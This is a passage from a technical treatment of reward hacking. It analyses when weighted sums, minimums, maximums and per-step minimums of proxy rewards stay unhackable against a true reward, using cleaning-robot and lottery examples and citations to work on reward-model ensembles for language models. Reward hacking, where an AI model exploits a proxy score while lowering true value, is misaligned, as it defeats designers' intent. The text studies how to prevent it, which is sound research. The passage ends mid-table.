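For this robot, the cone consists of all rewards [a,b,c] that are unhackable against [1,1,1]. A reward is in the cone exactly when each of its three numbers is at most the sum of the other two, so any two rooms together score at least as much as the third. These conditions also rule out negative numbers. Every reward in the cone is a weighted sum of [1,1,0], [0,1,1] and [1,0,1], with unique weights that are zero or positive. Subtracting any positive multiple of Q from P therefore gives a reward outside the cone.

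Subtraction sometimes preserves unhackability when the starting point lies well inside the cone. Subtracting P from twice the true reward gives [1,1,2], which is still unhackable because 2 is no more than 1 + 1. Subtracting 1.1 times P gives [0.9,0.9,2], which is hackable because 2 is more than 0.9 + 0.9. Negative weights therefore do not always cause hacking, but the preservation result does not cover them, so the designer has to check each case.

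The result applies to quantities that enter the sum with a positive weight. A penalty on a response's length is a negative weight on length, or equivalently a positive weight on brevity. The result therefore applies if brevity is unhackable, and knowing that length is unhackable doesn't help. Length and brevity can't both be non-trivial and unhackable against a non-trivial true reward, because their sum is constant.

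### What kind of object a minimum of returns is

The robot's table also shows that no ordinary reward for rooms can reproduce the minimum's ranking. Under the minimum, cleaning only the attic or only the kitchen ties with cleaning nothing. A reward for rooms could reproduce those ties only by giving 0 for both the attic and the kitchen. Cleaning both would then also tie with cleaning nothing, but the minimum ranks it higher.

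The same usually holds on all stochastic policies because, as Skalse and Abate prove, a single reward can match a ranking based on J₁, …, Jₖ only if some weighted sum of the k rewards, possibly with negative weights, also matches it.

1. Suppose a reward R reproduces the ranking. Two policies with identical returns under all k rewards tie in the objective, so they also tie under R.
2. The visit counts of the policies that take every action with positive probability fill an open region of the flat space of visit counts. By linearity, any shift within the flat space that leaves J₁, …, Jₖ unchanged must then leave R's return unchanged.
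3. A linear function that stays constant whenever k other linear functions do is a weighted sum of them, up to a constant. So R's return is a weighted sum of J₁, …, Jₖ plus a constant.

Skalse and Abate compare their result with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, which derives a group's preferences as a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Harsanyi's argument uses all probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes, whereas theirs can use only the distributions that policies can produce.

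A single reward usually cannot reproduce the minimum's ranking of policies unless one proxy is lowest under every policy. Suppose that proxy A is strictly lowest in one open region of policies and proxy B in another. The single reward would have to rank policies as A does in the first region and as B does in the second. But a linear return that matches A's ranking in one open region matches it everywhere, and the same holds for B, so A and B would have to be equivalent.

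If A and B are equivalent, a single reward can give the same ordering as the minimum of their returns, even when those returns cross. For example, if J runs from 0 to 10, the returns J and 2J − 5 cross at J = 5, but their minimum still rises whenever J does.

Designers might settle for a reward that has the same best policies as the minimum, even if it ranks the others differently. That is not always possible either. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with one state and three actions, whose rewards under two proxies are (3,0), (0,3) and (1,1). With γ = 0.9, the returns are:

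| Policy | First proxy | Second proxy | Equal-weight average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 30 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Always the second action | 0 | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Always the third action | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| First or second, by a fair coin at each step | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The coin policy is the only one that maximises the minimum. Under any ordinary reward, its return is halfway between the returns of the first two policies, so if it is best, those two must be best too, although their minimum is 0. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) proves more generally that, for some objectives concave in visit counts, no reward function has the same set of best policies. The minimum of returns is one such objective.

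If the rewards and the environment are known, a linear programme can still maximise the minimum exactly. It searches over visit counts and an extra number c, making c as large as possible while keeping it no higher than any proxy's return. Maximising the maximum is simpler, because it is enough to optimise each proxy separately and keep the policy with the highest score. These scores differ from a reward function in how they rank policies, and that ranking determines whether a score is hackable.

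### Capping the true return

A minimum of returns need not be the return of any reward, so it can be unhackable in a way that no reward can. For example, suppose a world has one state and two actions, which earn true rewards of 0 and 1, with γ = 0.9. A policy that takes the second action with probability p has a true return of 10p, which ranges from 0 to 10. A proxy that gives 0.6 at every step has a return of 6 under every policy, so it is trivial and therefore unhackable against every reward.

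The minimum of the two returns is the true return capped at 6:

M(π) = min(J(π), 6).

The preservation result implies that M is unhackable on all stochastic policies. M is not trivial, since it equals 2 for a policy with a true return of 2 and 5 for a policy with a true return of 5. It is also not equivalent to the true reward, since it equals 6 for policies with true returns of 7 and 9.

This is consistent with Theorem 1 of the 2022 paper, which excludes such proxies on open policy sets, because Skalse and colleagues prove it for returns that are linear in visit counts, and the capped return is not linear. Policies with p = 0.2 and p = 1 score 2 and 6, and the policy halfway between them, with p = 0.6, scores 6 instead of the 4 that linearity would require. The proof of Theorem 1 relies on a return having the same direction of fastest increase everywhere. M has the same direction as the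 true return below the cap but no direction above it, where every small change leaves it at 6. A linear return that was flat in one open region would be flat everywhere, and so trivial.

ReLU and tanh, two functions familiar from neural networks, are related in the same way. ReLU turns every negative number into 0 and leaves other numbers alone, while tanh is an S-shaped curve that always rises. No change of input raises one function and lowers the other. ReLU is thus a coarser version of tanh that ignores differences between negative inputs. Unhackable pairs that are neither trivial nor equivalent are easy to find among functions in general, but the linearity of returns rules them out for rewards. ReLU is also the maximum of its input and 0. Taking the maximum of the true return and a constant proxy likewise sets a floor, and all policies whose true return is below it tie.

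### Every continuous score of this kind

On the set of all stochastic policies, caps and floors are nearly the only possibilities. Any score that varies continuously with visit counts and is unhackable against a non-trivial true reward must be a non-decreasing function of the true return.

To see why, suppose that policies A and B have the same true return but A scores lower. If their true return is not the highest possible, shifting A's visit counts slightly towards those of a policy with a higher true return gives a policy that has a higher true return than B but, if the shift is small enough, still a lower score. If their true return is the highest possible, shifting B slightly towards a policy with a lower true return gives a policy that has a lower true return than A but still a higher score. Either way, the score is hackable. So if a score is unhackable, policies with equal true returns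 must have equal scores, and a policy with a higher true return can't have a lower score.

*Monotonicity of Equilibria in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2023) proves that functions are comonotonic exactly when each is a non-decreasing function of their sum, a result that holds on any policy set. For the capped return, let s = J + M. Both J and M equal s/2 up to s = 12, after which J equals s − 6 and M stays at 6. On a finite policy set, M need not be a function of J alone. For example, the robot's proxy [1,1,0] gives the attic and the kitchen different scores, although their true values are equal.

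On the set of all stochastic policies, each unhackable proxy's return is a linear function of the true return, cᵢ·J + dᵢ, with cᵢ positive or zero. The minimum of these returns is the lowest line at each value of J. If every cᵢ is positive, the minimum always rises with J, so it is equivalent to the true reward and ranks policies the same way. Only a trivial proxy, with cᵢ = 0, can add a flat stretch. For example, the minimum of J, 0.5J + 2 and 6 equals J up to J = 4, rises half as fast up to J = 8, and is flat from there. The median can have both a floor and a cap. For example, the median of J, 3 and 7 equals J between 3 and 7, stays at 3 below that range, and stays at 7 above it.

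Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of specifying what a system should do. The capped return and the minimum of returns are both what they call "outer" objectives, which apply a function to expected returns rather than to each run. They prove that some outer objectives can't be expressed by scoring each run separately, even if the score can depend on any feature of the whole run. Their example is an objective that requires a particular run to occur with probability at least 0.5 and ignores any increase beyond that. Scoring that run higher than the others would reward every increase in its probability, including those above 0.5.

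That objective is also a non-decreasing function of a return, so it is unhackable against that return. But a designer has to apply the threshold or cap to the policy's average return, because applying it to each run's return can change the ranking of policies.

Maximising a score capped at 6 also guarantees only a true return of at least 6. Moving from a true return of 9 to one of 7 leaves the capped score at 6, so it does not count as hacking. The cap does not make the proxy easier to write either. The policies below the cap include an open set, so by Theorem 1 the uncapped proxy still can't leave out anything that affects the true return.

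## Taking the minimum or maximum at every step

The preservation result applies to the minimum or maximum of the proxies' returns. If the minimum or maximum is instead taken over their rewards at each step, it can come from a different proxy for each state and action, and the resulting reward can be hackable even when every proxy is unhackable.

### The cleaning robot

On the robot's eight deterministic policies, the proxies [1,1,0] and [0,1,1] are each unhackable against the true reward [1,1,1]. Their per-step minimum is [0,1,0], because one proxy gives 0 for the kitchen and the other gives 0 for the attic.

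| Rooms cleaned | True return | Return under each proxy | Minimum of returns | Per-step minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attic, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| bedroom | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Switching from the attic and kitchen to the bedroom alone raises the return under the per-step minimum from 0 to 1 but lowers the true return from 2 to 1, so the combination is hackable. Neither proxy scores the bedroom above the attic and kitchen together. The per-step minimum does because it takes the kitchen's 0 from one proxy and the attic's 0 from the other, which gives the two rooms a lower total than either proxy gives them.

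Research on robust planning, which looks for policies that do well under the worst reward in a set, has a similar problem. A set is called rectangular if the worst reward can be chosen separately for each state. *Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) shows that when the set is not rectangular, the standard step-by-step method finds the worst case over the smallest rectangular set containing it. That set can be much larger, and the resulting policy can be too cautious. The reward [0,1,0] is like the extra rewards in the larger set, since it matches neither proxy.

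The per-step minimum is nevertheless convenient because it is an ordinary reward function that standard training methods can use. As *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out, the worst reward does not depend on the policy when it is chosen separately for each state and action. With the minimum of returns, however, the lowest proxy can change whenever the policy does.

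The per-step maximum of the robot's two proxies is [1,1,1], the true reward. For this robot, the maximum of unhackable proxies is always unhackable. As shown earlier, a proxy is unhackable against [1,1,1] exactly when each of its three numbers is at most the sum of the other two. Let [a,b,c] be the per-step maximum, and suppose a comes from proxy P. Then a is at most the sum of P's other two numbers, which are at most b and c. So a ≤ b + c, and the same argument works for b and c. The argument does not work for the minimum, which can lower P's other two numbers while leaving a unchanged.

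The maximum loses this advantage if every sign is reversed, making the true reward [−1,−1,−1] and the proxies [−1,−1,0] and [0,−1,−1]. Both proxies are still unhackable, because reversing the signs reverses the proxy and true rankings together. But their per-step maximum is [0,−1,0]. Moving from the bedroom alone to the attic and kitchen raises the return under this maximum from −1 to 0 but lowers the true return from −1 to −2. Since max(x,y) = −min(−x,−y), reversing the signs turns every counterexample for one rule into a counterexample for the other.

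### A choice between three actions

A per-step minimum can fail even when the proxies leave nothing out, unlike the robot's proxies, which each leave out a room. Suppose a policy chooses once among three actions with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Proxy A equals the true reward, and proxy B is half the true reward plus 0.75. Both are equivalent to the true reward on all stochastic policies.

| Choice | True reward and proxy A | Proxy B | Per-step minimum | Per-step maximum |
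|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst action | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Middle action | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Best action | 2 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 2 |
| Lottery: worst 48%, best 52% | 1.04 | 1.27 | 0.91 | 1.40 |

The lottery scores higher than the middle action under the true reward and both proxies, but lower under the per-step minimum. Switching from the lottery to the middle action raises the score under the minimum from 0.91 to 1 but lowers the true return from 1.04 to 1. The same reversal happens whenever the lottery picks the best action with a probability between 50 and about 57 per cent.

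The per-step minimum rises by 1 from the worst action to the middle one but by only 0.75 from the middle to the best, so it undervalues lotteries. The per-step maximum rises by 0.5 and then by 0.75, so it overvalues them. For example, the maximum gives 1.31 to a lottery with a 45 per cent chance of the best action, more than the 1.25 it gives to the middle action, although the lottery's true return is only 0.9.

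Theorem 1 of the 2022 paper also applies to a per-step minimum, because the minimum is a single reward function. On the set of all stochastic policies, it is therefore unhackable only if it is trivial or equivalent to the true reward. Ranking individual actions correctly is not enough to make it unhackable. Skalse and colleagues give a similar example, in which the true reward is bell-shaped along a line and the proxy is step-shaped and looks like a simplification of it. Moving left or right from a certain point with equal probability has a higher true return than staying there, but a lower proxy return.

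### Why choosing with certainty helps only in a single decision

The problem disappears if the policy makes only one decision and must choose its action deterministically. Each policy is then a single action, and each proxy's return is its reward for that action. The per-step minimum therefore equals the minimum of the returns, so the preservation result applies. In the example, the minimum gives the three actions scores of 0, 1 and 1.75, which ranks them correctly.

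With several decisions, a policy can combine good and bad actions without randomising. Suppose the same choice comes up twice and γ = 0.9:

| Policy | True return | Per-step minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Best action, then worst | 2 | 1.75 |
| Middle action twice | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 |

Both policies are deterministic, but the per-step minimum ranks them in the wrong order. The discount gives the two decisions different weights, which play the same role as the probabilities in the lottery.

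A language model that gives one fixed response to each prompt has the same problem, because its return is an average over prompts. Suppose nine equally common prompts each allow a worst, middle and best response with the rewards above. Giving the best response to five prompts and the worst to four yields a true total of 10, while giving the middle response to all nine yields 9. Under the per-step minimum, these totals become 8.75 and 9, which reverses the ranking.

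### Units, zero points and shaping

These failures occur because some changes to a proxy reward can alter the per-step minimum without altering the proxy's ranking of all policies. As explained earlier, these changes include multiplying the reward by a positive number, redistributing it among the possible next states, and applying potential shaping.

Taking the per-step minimum can change which option ranks higher, even when the two rewards differ only in their units. Suppose the true rewards are −1, 0 and 1, and a proxy doubles them. The minimum of the two is then −2, 0 and 1. A lottery with a 60 per cent chance of 1 and a 40 per cent chance of −1 has a true return of 0.2, which is better than the middle action's 0, but its return under the minimum is −0.2, which is worse.

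**Redistribution.** Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. One proxy gives a reward of 1 in either state, while the other gives 2 in one state and 0 in the other. Both average 1, but their minimum in each state averages only 0.5. Averaging each proxy over the next states before taking the minimum avoids this problem.

Whether the per-step minimum is hackable can depend on where each proxy's zero point is set. Suppose the robot passes through all three rooms and chooses in each whether to clean or skip it. The proxy [1,1,0] is changed to give an extra 1 for being in the kitchen, whether or not the robot cleans it, and [0,1,1] is changed in the same way for the attic. Every policy gains the same amount, so neither proxy's ranking changes. Cleaning any room now earns 1 under both proxies, while skipping it earns 0 under at least one of them. The per-step minimum,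 which was hackable before the change, is now the true reward.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that shaping by a potential Φ lowers the total reward of every run starting in state s by Φ(s). Taking the minimum or maximum at each step can stop the amounts that shaping adds and subtracts from cancelling.

Suppose one proxy is the true reward, and the other is the true reward plus the kitchen shaping from the earlier example. With γ = 0.9, the shaping adds 9 on entering the kitchen, −1 for each further step inside and −10 on leaving. The per-step minimum keeps only the negative shaping terms, so every visit lowers the return by 9, discounted to the moment of entry, however long it lasts. A visit with a true value of 5 is therefore valued at −4. The per-step maximum keeps only the positive term, so the robot can earn 9 repeatedly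 by walking in and out of the kitchen without cleaning anything.

Reward models for language models often have no fixed zero point, because they learn from comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. These comparisons depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding a constant to all of a model's rewards for a prompt doesn't affect how well it fits them. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) call the minimum and median of several reward models "meaningless" if the models have different constants. They add a small training penalty that pushes the sum of the two rewards in each comparison towards zero. Models trained on separate scores for individual responses do not need this correction.

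### The 2017 experiment that favoured the per-step minimum

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) compared the two kinds of minimum in an early experiment on planning with uncertain rewards. It treats the reward a designer writes as evidence about the true reward. A robot samples candidate rewards that could explain the designer's choice, then plans a path that does well under the worst of them. The robot moves around a grid of dirt, grass and target cells. The test map also contains lava, which the designer did not consider, so the candidates can assign it different values.

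The paper's appendix describes two ways to take the worst case. For a fixed path, the first uses the candidate reward with the lowest total return, and the second uses the lowest candidate reward at each time step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the per-step version is more conservative because the worst candidate can change from one step to the next.

They also found that candidate rewards need a common reference point. Suppose two candidates score two actions as follows:

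| Action | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Minimum | Minimum after setting the second action to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Subtracting the second action's score from each column changes neither candidate's preferences, but the second action now has the higher minimum instead of the first. In general, an action set to zero under every candidate has the highest minimum unless all the candidates prefer the same other action to it.

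Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points:

- **The initial state.** Its reward is set to zero under every candidate, so a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is.
- **Behaviour in training.** The average features seen when optimising the designer's reward on the training map are set to zero, so an uncertain robot tries to reproduce familiar conditions.
- **Other possible paths.** Each candidate's score for a path is adjusted for the total reward available under that candidate.

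The training reference worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps. But the choice between the two minimums made the biggest difference overall, and the per-step version was substantially more robust. They suggest this is because the robot considers only a limited sample of candidates. The per-step minimum is cautious about every type of cell if each type has a low reward under some candidate, whereas the minimum over the whole path needs a single candidate that gives low rewards to all the dangerous types at once.

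For example, suppose one candidate gives −10 for lava and +10 for ice, and another gives the opposite. A path that crosses one cell of each totals 0 under both candidates, so the minimum over the whole path is 0. Taking the minimum at each step gives −10 for each cell, or −20 in total, so the robot avoids both lava and ice.

The per-step minimum can be hackable despite this result. The preservation result did not guarantee that the whole-path minimum was unhackable either, because the candidates were not known to be unhackable and some could have rewarded lava. The per-step minimum helped by combining low rewards from different candidates, which is also what makes [0,1,0] hackable in the cleaning example. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main experiments measured how often the robot entered lava, not whether the score ranked every pair of policies correctly. A robot that avoids everything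 uncertain can do well on that measure while missing better paths. They acknowledge that their robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

Liampas (2023) found a similar drawback in a follow-up, *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*. On a 12-by-12 grid, the paper compared the minimum reward in each state, over 10 or 100 sampled rewards, with the average reward minus a penalty for variance. A small variance penalty did best, losing the least true reward and approaching the optimal policy fastest. But while the true reward was still uncertain, the cautious planner chose very safe routes that earned much less reward. Liampas calls the tendency to ignore safe but rewarding routes "blindness to success". The grid-world results also do not show that the variance penalty is unhackable, because subtracting variance can reverse the ranking of policies, as shown earlier.

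### How recent methods choose a reference point

More recent methods usually measure each reward relative to a reference behaviour. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* subtracts each ensemble member's average score for the prompt, then takes the minimum across members for each response. It calculates each member's average on data that the member did not train on. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) subtracts each candidate reward's expected value under a reference distribution of runs. Both corrections give the rewards a common zero point, but the rewards can still be in different units.

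In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider the set of all rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy and a fixed mean and standard deviation under a reference policy. The choice of mean and standard deviation does not affect how their method ranks policies. The method uses a single worst-case reward for the whole policy, so it takes a minimum of returns rather than a minimum of rewards at each step. It gives a lower bound on how much a policy improves on the reference policy if the true reward is in the set and the policy takes only actions that the reference policy sometimes takes in the same state.

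Standardising scores within a group of responses also fixes the zero point and units. *RVPO* (2026) describes a training method that takes each reward, subtracts its average over the responses sampled for a prompt, and divides by its standard deviation, before averaging the different rewards. In the three-action example, a group containing each action once gives scores of about −1.22, 0 and 1.22 under both proxies. The minimum of the two standardised proxies would then rank every lottery correctly. But the zero point and units both depend on the sampled responses, so they can change as training changes the policy.

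Another approach is to minimise regret, the difference between a policy's return and the best possible return under the same reward. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the policy whose worst regret over a set of plausible rewards is smallest. Adding a constant to a reward changes both returns equally, so regret stays the same. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this reason for using regret instead of anchoring rewards to a sample average or to a reference response such as "I don't know".

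In the table of two candidates above, the first action has regrets of 0 and 1, and the second has regrets of 3 and 0. The first action therefore has the smaller worst regret, wherever each candidate's zero point is set. But the choice still depends on units, because multiplying candidate 2 by 10 raises the first action's worst regret to 10 and makes the second action the better choice.

For a fixed list of proxies, minimising the worst regret of a whole policy is the same as maximising

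min over i of [Jᵢ(π) − Jᵢ*],

where Jᵢ* is the highest return possible under proxy i. This is a minimum of returns with each proxy's best policy as its zero point, so it preserves unhackability. Calculating regret separately for each action and then adding the results has no such guarantee.

### When a per-step minimum is safe

If all the proxies are non-trivial and equivalent to the true reward, standardising them is enough to make the per-step minimum safe. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, develop a way to do this as part of a method for measuring how much two rewards differ. One version replaces a proxy's reward for taking action a in state s with

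R(s,a) + γ · E[V(s′)] − V(s),

where V(s) is the proxy's expected discounted reward when following a fixed reference policy from state s, and E averages over the possible next states s′. This measures how much better or worse the action is than following the reference policy. It removes the effects of shaping and redistribution, and dividing the result by its overall size removes the units. Rewards that rank all policies alike then become identical, so their minimum is safe.

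On all stochastic policies, every non-trivial unhackable proxy is equivalent to the true reward, so this method makes all such proxies identical. Combining them is then safe but unnecessary, because the result is the same as any one of them. Trivial proxies must be removed first because they become 0 everywhere, and taking the minimum with one would replace every positive standardised reward with 0. In the three-action example, this would give rewards of −1.22, 0 and 0, which form a hackable proxy.

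On a finite policy set, unhackable proxies need not be equivalent, and standardising them may not make their per-step minimum unhackable. In the cleaning robot example, the minimum is still proportional to [0,1,0] and hackable if the reference policy skips every room, but it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does if the reference policy cleans every room.

A per-step minimum of unhackable proxies is also safe in these cases:

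- **One proxy is always lowest.** If the same proxy gives the lowest reward for every state and action, the minimum is simply that proxy.
- **There is one decision, made with certainty.** From a fixed starting state, the per-step minimum is then the same as the minimum of returns.
- **The true reward has only two values.** Suppose the true reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and each proxy is cᵢ times this reward plus dᵢ, with cᵢ ≥ 0 and the same constants in every state. The minimum never scores a pass below a fail, so it also has this form.
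- **The margin of error is the same everywhere.** If the worst case subtracts the same amount from an unhackable reward for every state and action, it lowers every policy's return equally. A margin that varies between actions can change the ranking.

Sometimes the designer wants the minimum at each step. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a car crash, where the risk of injury depends on the force of each impact, and many light impacts do not add up to one severe impact. If the true reward is the minimum of several quantities at each step, and the proxies measure those quantities exactly, the combination equals the true reward. The units and zero points are then part of what the designer wants, so the designer should not standardise them away.

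In all other cases, the designer has to test the combined reward directly against the true reward, like any single proxy.

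## Whether combining can make hackable proxies unhackable

The preservation result only helps a designer whose proxies are already unhackable. By Theorem 1 of the 2022 paper, a proxy is unhackable on the set of all stochastic policies only if it is trivial or equivalent to the true reward, so in practice each proxy is hackable. A weighted sum of hackable proxies can still be unhackable if the proxies jointly contain the true reward and the weights are exactly right, but a minimum or maximum of their returns is always hackable.

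The derivations below use all stochastic policies and a non-trivial true reward.

### When a weighted sum works

A weighted sum of returns is the return of an ordinary reward, so Theorem 1 applies to it. If the sum is non-trivial and unhackable, then

w₁J₁(π) + … + wₖJₖ(π) = c · J(π) + d, with c > 0,

where J is the true return and c and d are the same for every policy. Rearranging gives the true return as a weighted sum of the proxies' returns, plus a constant. The designer therefore needs two things. The true return must lie in the span of the proxies' returns, which means that some choice of weights reproduces it up to a constant. The designer must also use those weights, up to a common factor.

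A lemma in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) implies that the span condition fails exactly when some change of policy alters the true return but none of the proxies' returns. One such change is enough to show that no weights, positive or negative, will work.

Suppose the cleaning robot chooses a probability of cleaning each room, and the designer combines the three one-room proxies, [1,0,0], [0,1,0] and [0,0,1]. Each is hackable against the true reward [1,1,1], but as noted earlier, equal weights recover it. Weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 fail:

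| Policy | True return | Equal weights | Weights 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom always | 1 | 0.3333 | 0.3300 |
| Attic with probability 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.3267 | 0.3332 |

Moving from the first policy to the second raises the score with unequal weights but slightly lowers the true return. The score equals 0.33 times the true return plus 0.01 times the probability of cleaning the attic, so a move that raises the score can lower the true return by at most 1/33.

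If the weights must sum to one, only equal weights make the combination unhackable here. Redundant proxies allow more choices. For example, adding the proxy [1,1,0] lets the designer shift weight onto it from the attic and bedroom proxies. But whenever two of the proxies are non-trivial and neither equivalent nor opposite to each other, the set of weights that work has zero volume in the space of all weights, so a designer who picks weights by trial and error will almost certainly miss it.

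Averaging hackable proxies can also produce an unhackable one if their errors cancel. The proxies [1.5,1,0.5] and [0.5,1,1.5] have equal and opposite errors for the attic and kitchen, so their average is the true reward. Averaging many proxies with independent errors reduces the error, but almost never to exactly zero, and the average remains hackable.

The span condition is harder to meet in larger environments. If the proxies' errors have no special structure, the designer needs as many proxies as the flat space of visit counts has dimensions before their span is sure to include the true return. One proxy per room is enough for the robot because its rewards depend only on which rooms it cleans.

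### Why a minimum or maximum of returns fails

As shown earlier, any continuous score that is unhackable on all stochastic policies must be a non-decreasing function of the true return.

The minimum of returns, M, is continuous, so this applies to it. Suppose M is unhackable and non-trivial.

1. Take an open region of policies in which one proxy is lowest throughout. There, M equals that proxy's return, so the proxy never reverses the true ranking within the region.
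2. By Theorem 1, that proxy is either trivial or equivalent to the true reward in the region. Returns are linear, so the same is true on the whole policy set.
3. If the lowest proxy were trivial in every such region, M would be constant in each one. These regions cover all policies except some boundaries, and M cannot jump at a boundary, so M would be constant everywhere and therefore trivial.
4. So at least one proxy must already be equivalent to the true reward.

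Hackable proxies are neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, so if every proxy is hackable, the minimum of their returns is hackable too. The same proof works for the maximum, the median and any other continuous rule whose output is always one of its inputs.

The robot's three room proxies show the difference. Their equally weighted sum is unhackable, but the minimum and maximum of their returns are both hackable:

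| Attic, bedroom, kitchen | True return | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Moving from the first policy to the second raises the minimum from 0.4 to 0.5 and lowers the true return from 2.4 to 1.5. Moving from the third to the fourth raises the maximum from 0.9 to 1 and lowers the true return from 2.7 to 1.

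A combination can be hackable even if it includes a perfect proxy. The return of the hackable proxy [1,0,0] is the probability of cleaning the attic, and it is never higher than the return of the perfect proxy [1,1,1]. The minimum of the two is therefore always the hackable proxy's return. The maximum is always the true return, but only because the hackable proxy never affects it.

Taking the minimum or maximum at each step can sometimes repair hackable proxies. On all stochastic policies, [1,1,0] and [0,1,1] are both hackable, but their per-step maximum is the true reward, [1,1,1]. This is because neither proxy overvalues any room and at least one values each room correctly. Similarly, the per-step minimum of [2,1,1] and [1,1,2] is the true reward because neither proxy undervalues any room. The proxies must also share units and zero points, so this repair is at least as fragile as one that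 needs exact weights.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

A designer usually can't check directly whether the true reward is a weighted sum of the proxies, because the true reward is what they are unable to write down. Harsanyi's theorem about a society's preferences over lotteries offers an indirect check. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, state it in two parts, both for individuals and a society that maximise expected utility:

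- If society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is, society's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant. Some weights may be negative.
- If society ranks one lottery at least as high as another whenever every individual does, the weights can all be zero or positive.

In the reward setting, policies correspond to lotteries, proxies to individuals, and the true reward to society. The second part then implies that if the true reward never opposes a preference that all the proxies share, it is equivalent to some weighted sum of the proxies with nonnegative weights.

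Harsanyi's own proof contains a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), and later writers have supplied several others. One route uses Farkas' lemma, a result about vectors. Given vectors r₁, …, rₖ and r, the lemma guarantees that exactly one of the following is true:

- r is a weighted sum of r₁, …, rₖ with weights that are zero or positive;
- some direction v satisfies v·rᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, but v·r < 0.

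The nonnegative weighted sums of r₁, …, rₖ form a cone. If r lies outside the cone, let q be the point of the cone nearest to r. The direction from r to q is then a suitable v.

The proof for rewards has three steps.

1. Let r₁, …, rₖ and r be the directions in which the proxies' returns and the true return rise fastest, as in the proof of Theorem 1.
2. Suppose the true return is not a nonnegative weighted sum of the proxies' returns plus a constant. By Farkas' lemma, there is a direction v in which no proxy's return falls but the true return does.
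3. Start from a policy that takes every action with positive probability, and shift its visit counts slightly along v. The result is another policy. Every proxy ranks it at least as high as the first, but the true reward ranks it lower, which contradicts the assumption.

*Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) uses the lemma in the same way to show when a combined group's preferences respect those of its parts. The converse of the theorem follows immediately because a sum with nonnegative weights cannot fall if none of its terms does. So combining hackable proxies with nonnegative weights can make them unhackable exactly when the true reward respects their unanimous preferences.

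If the designer finds a new policy that scores at least as well on every proxy, but people who examine it carefully find it worse, no nonnegative weights will make the sum unhackable. A negative weight may still work. For example, [1,1,2] and [0,0,1] both reward the kitchen too much compared with the other rooms. Shifting effort from the attic to the kitchen can raise both proxies while lowering the true return, but subtracting the second proxy from the first gives [1,1,1].

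The theorem shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't identify them. The true rewards [1,1,1] and [3,1,1] are both consistent with every unanimous preference of the three room proxies, because neither return can fall if every room is cleaned at least as often. The proxy scores are also the same in both cases. A designer who can't tell which reward is the true one therefore doesn't know whether to use equal weights or weights of 3, 1 and 1, and either choice is hackable if the other is correct.

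Only comparisons on which the proxies disagree give information about the weights. If the designer knows that cleaning only the attic is exactly as good as cleaning only the bedroom, those two weights must be equal. With k independent proxies, k − 1 suitable ties like this fix all the weights up to scale. Strict preferences give only a range. If the designer prefers the attic for certain to a 90 per cent chance of the bedroom, and the bedroom for certain to a 90 per cent chance of the attic, the ratio of the two weights lies between 0.9 and about 1.11. More such preferences can narrow this range but never reduce it to a single value.

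The loss from wrong weights depends on which trade-offs the environment allows. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that include everything people care about but trade it off incorrectly. In one example, the true value is 2a + b and the proxy is a + 2b, for two attributes a and b. If the possible values of a and b fill a quarter circle of radius 1, the highest true value is about 2.24, but maximising the proxy gives a true value of about 1.79.

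Other proxies can do worse. Cross and colleagues consider the Pareto frontier, the points at which no attribute can rise without another falling. They prove that for any point on the frontier, some continuous proxy that increases in every attribute leads a powerful optimiser there. On the quarter circle, one such point is a = 0 and b = 1, where the true value is only 1. They give the example of a restaurant that serves as many meals as possible and ignores customer satisfaction, although its objective rewards both. The theorem does not establish how likely training is to produce such a proxy.

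### When every proxy leaves out the same thing

Correct weights are no help if all the proxies share an omission. Suppose the house has a fourth room, a hall, and the true reward is [1,1,1,1]. The designer has proxies for the attic and bedroom only. The following change of policy raises their sum, minimum and maximum but lowers the true return:

| Policy | True return | Sum | Minimum | Maximum |
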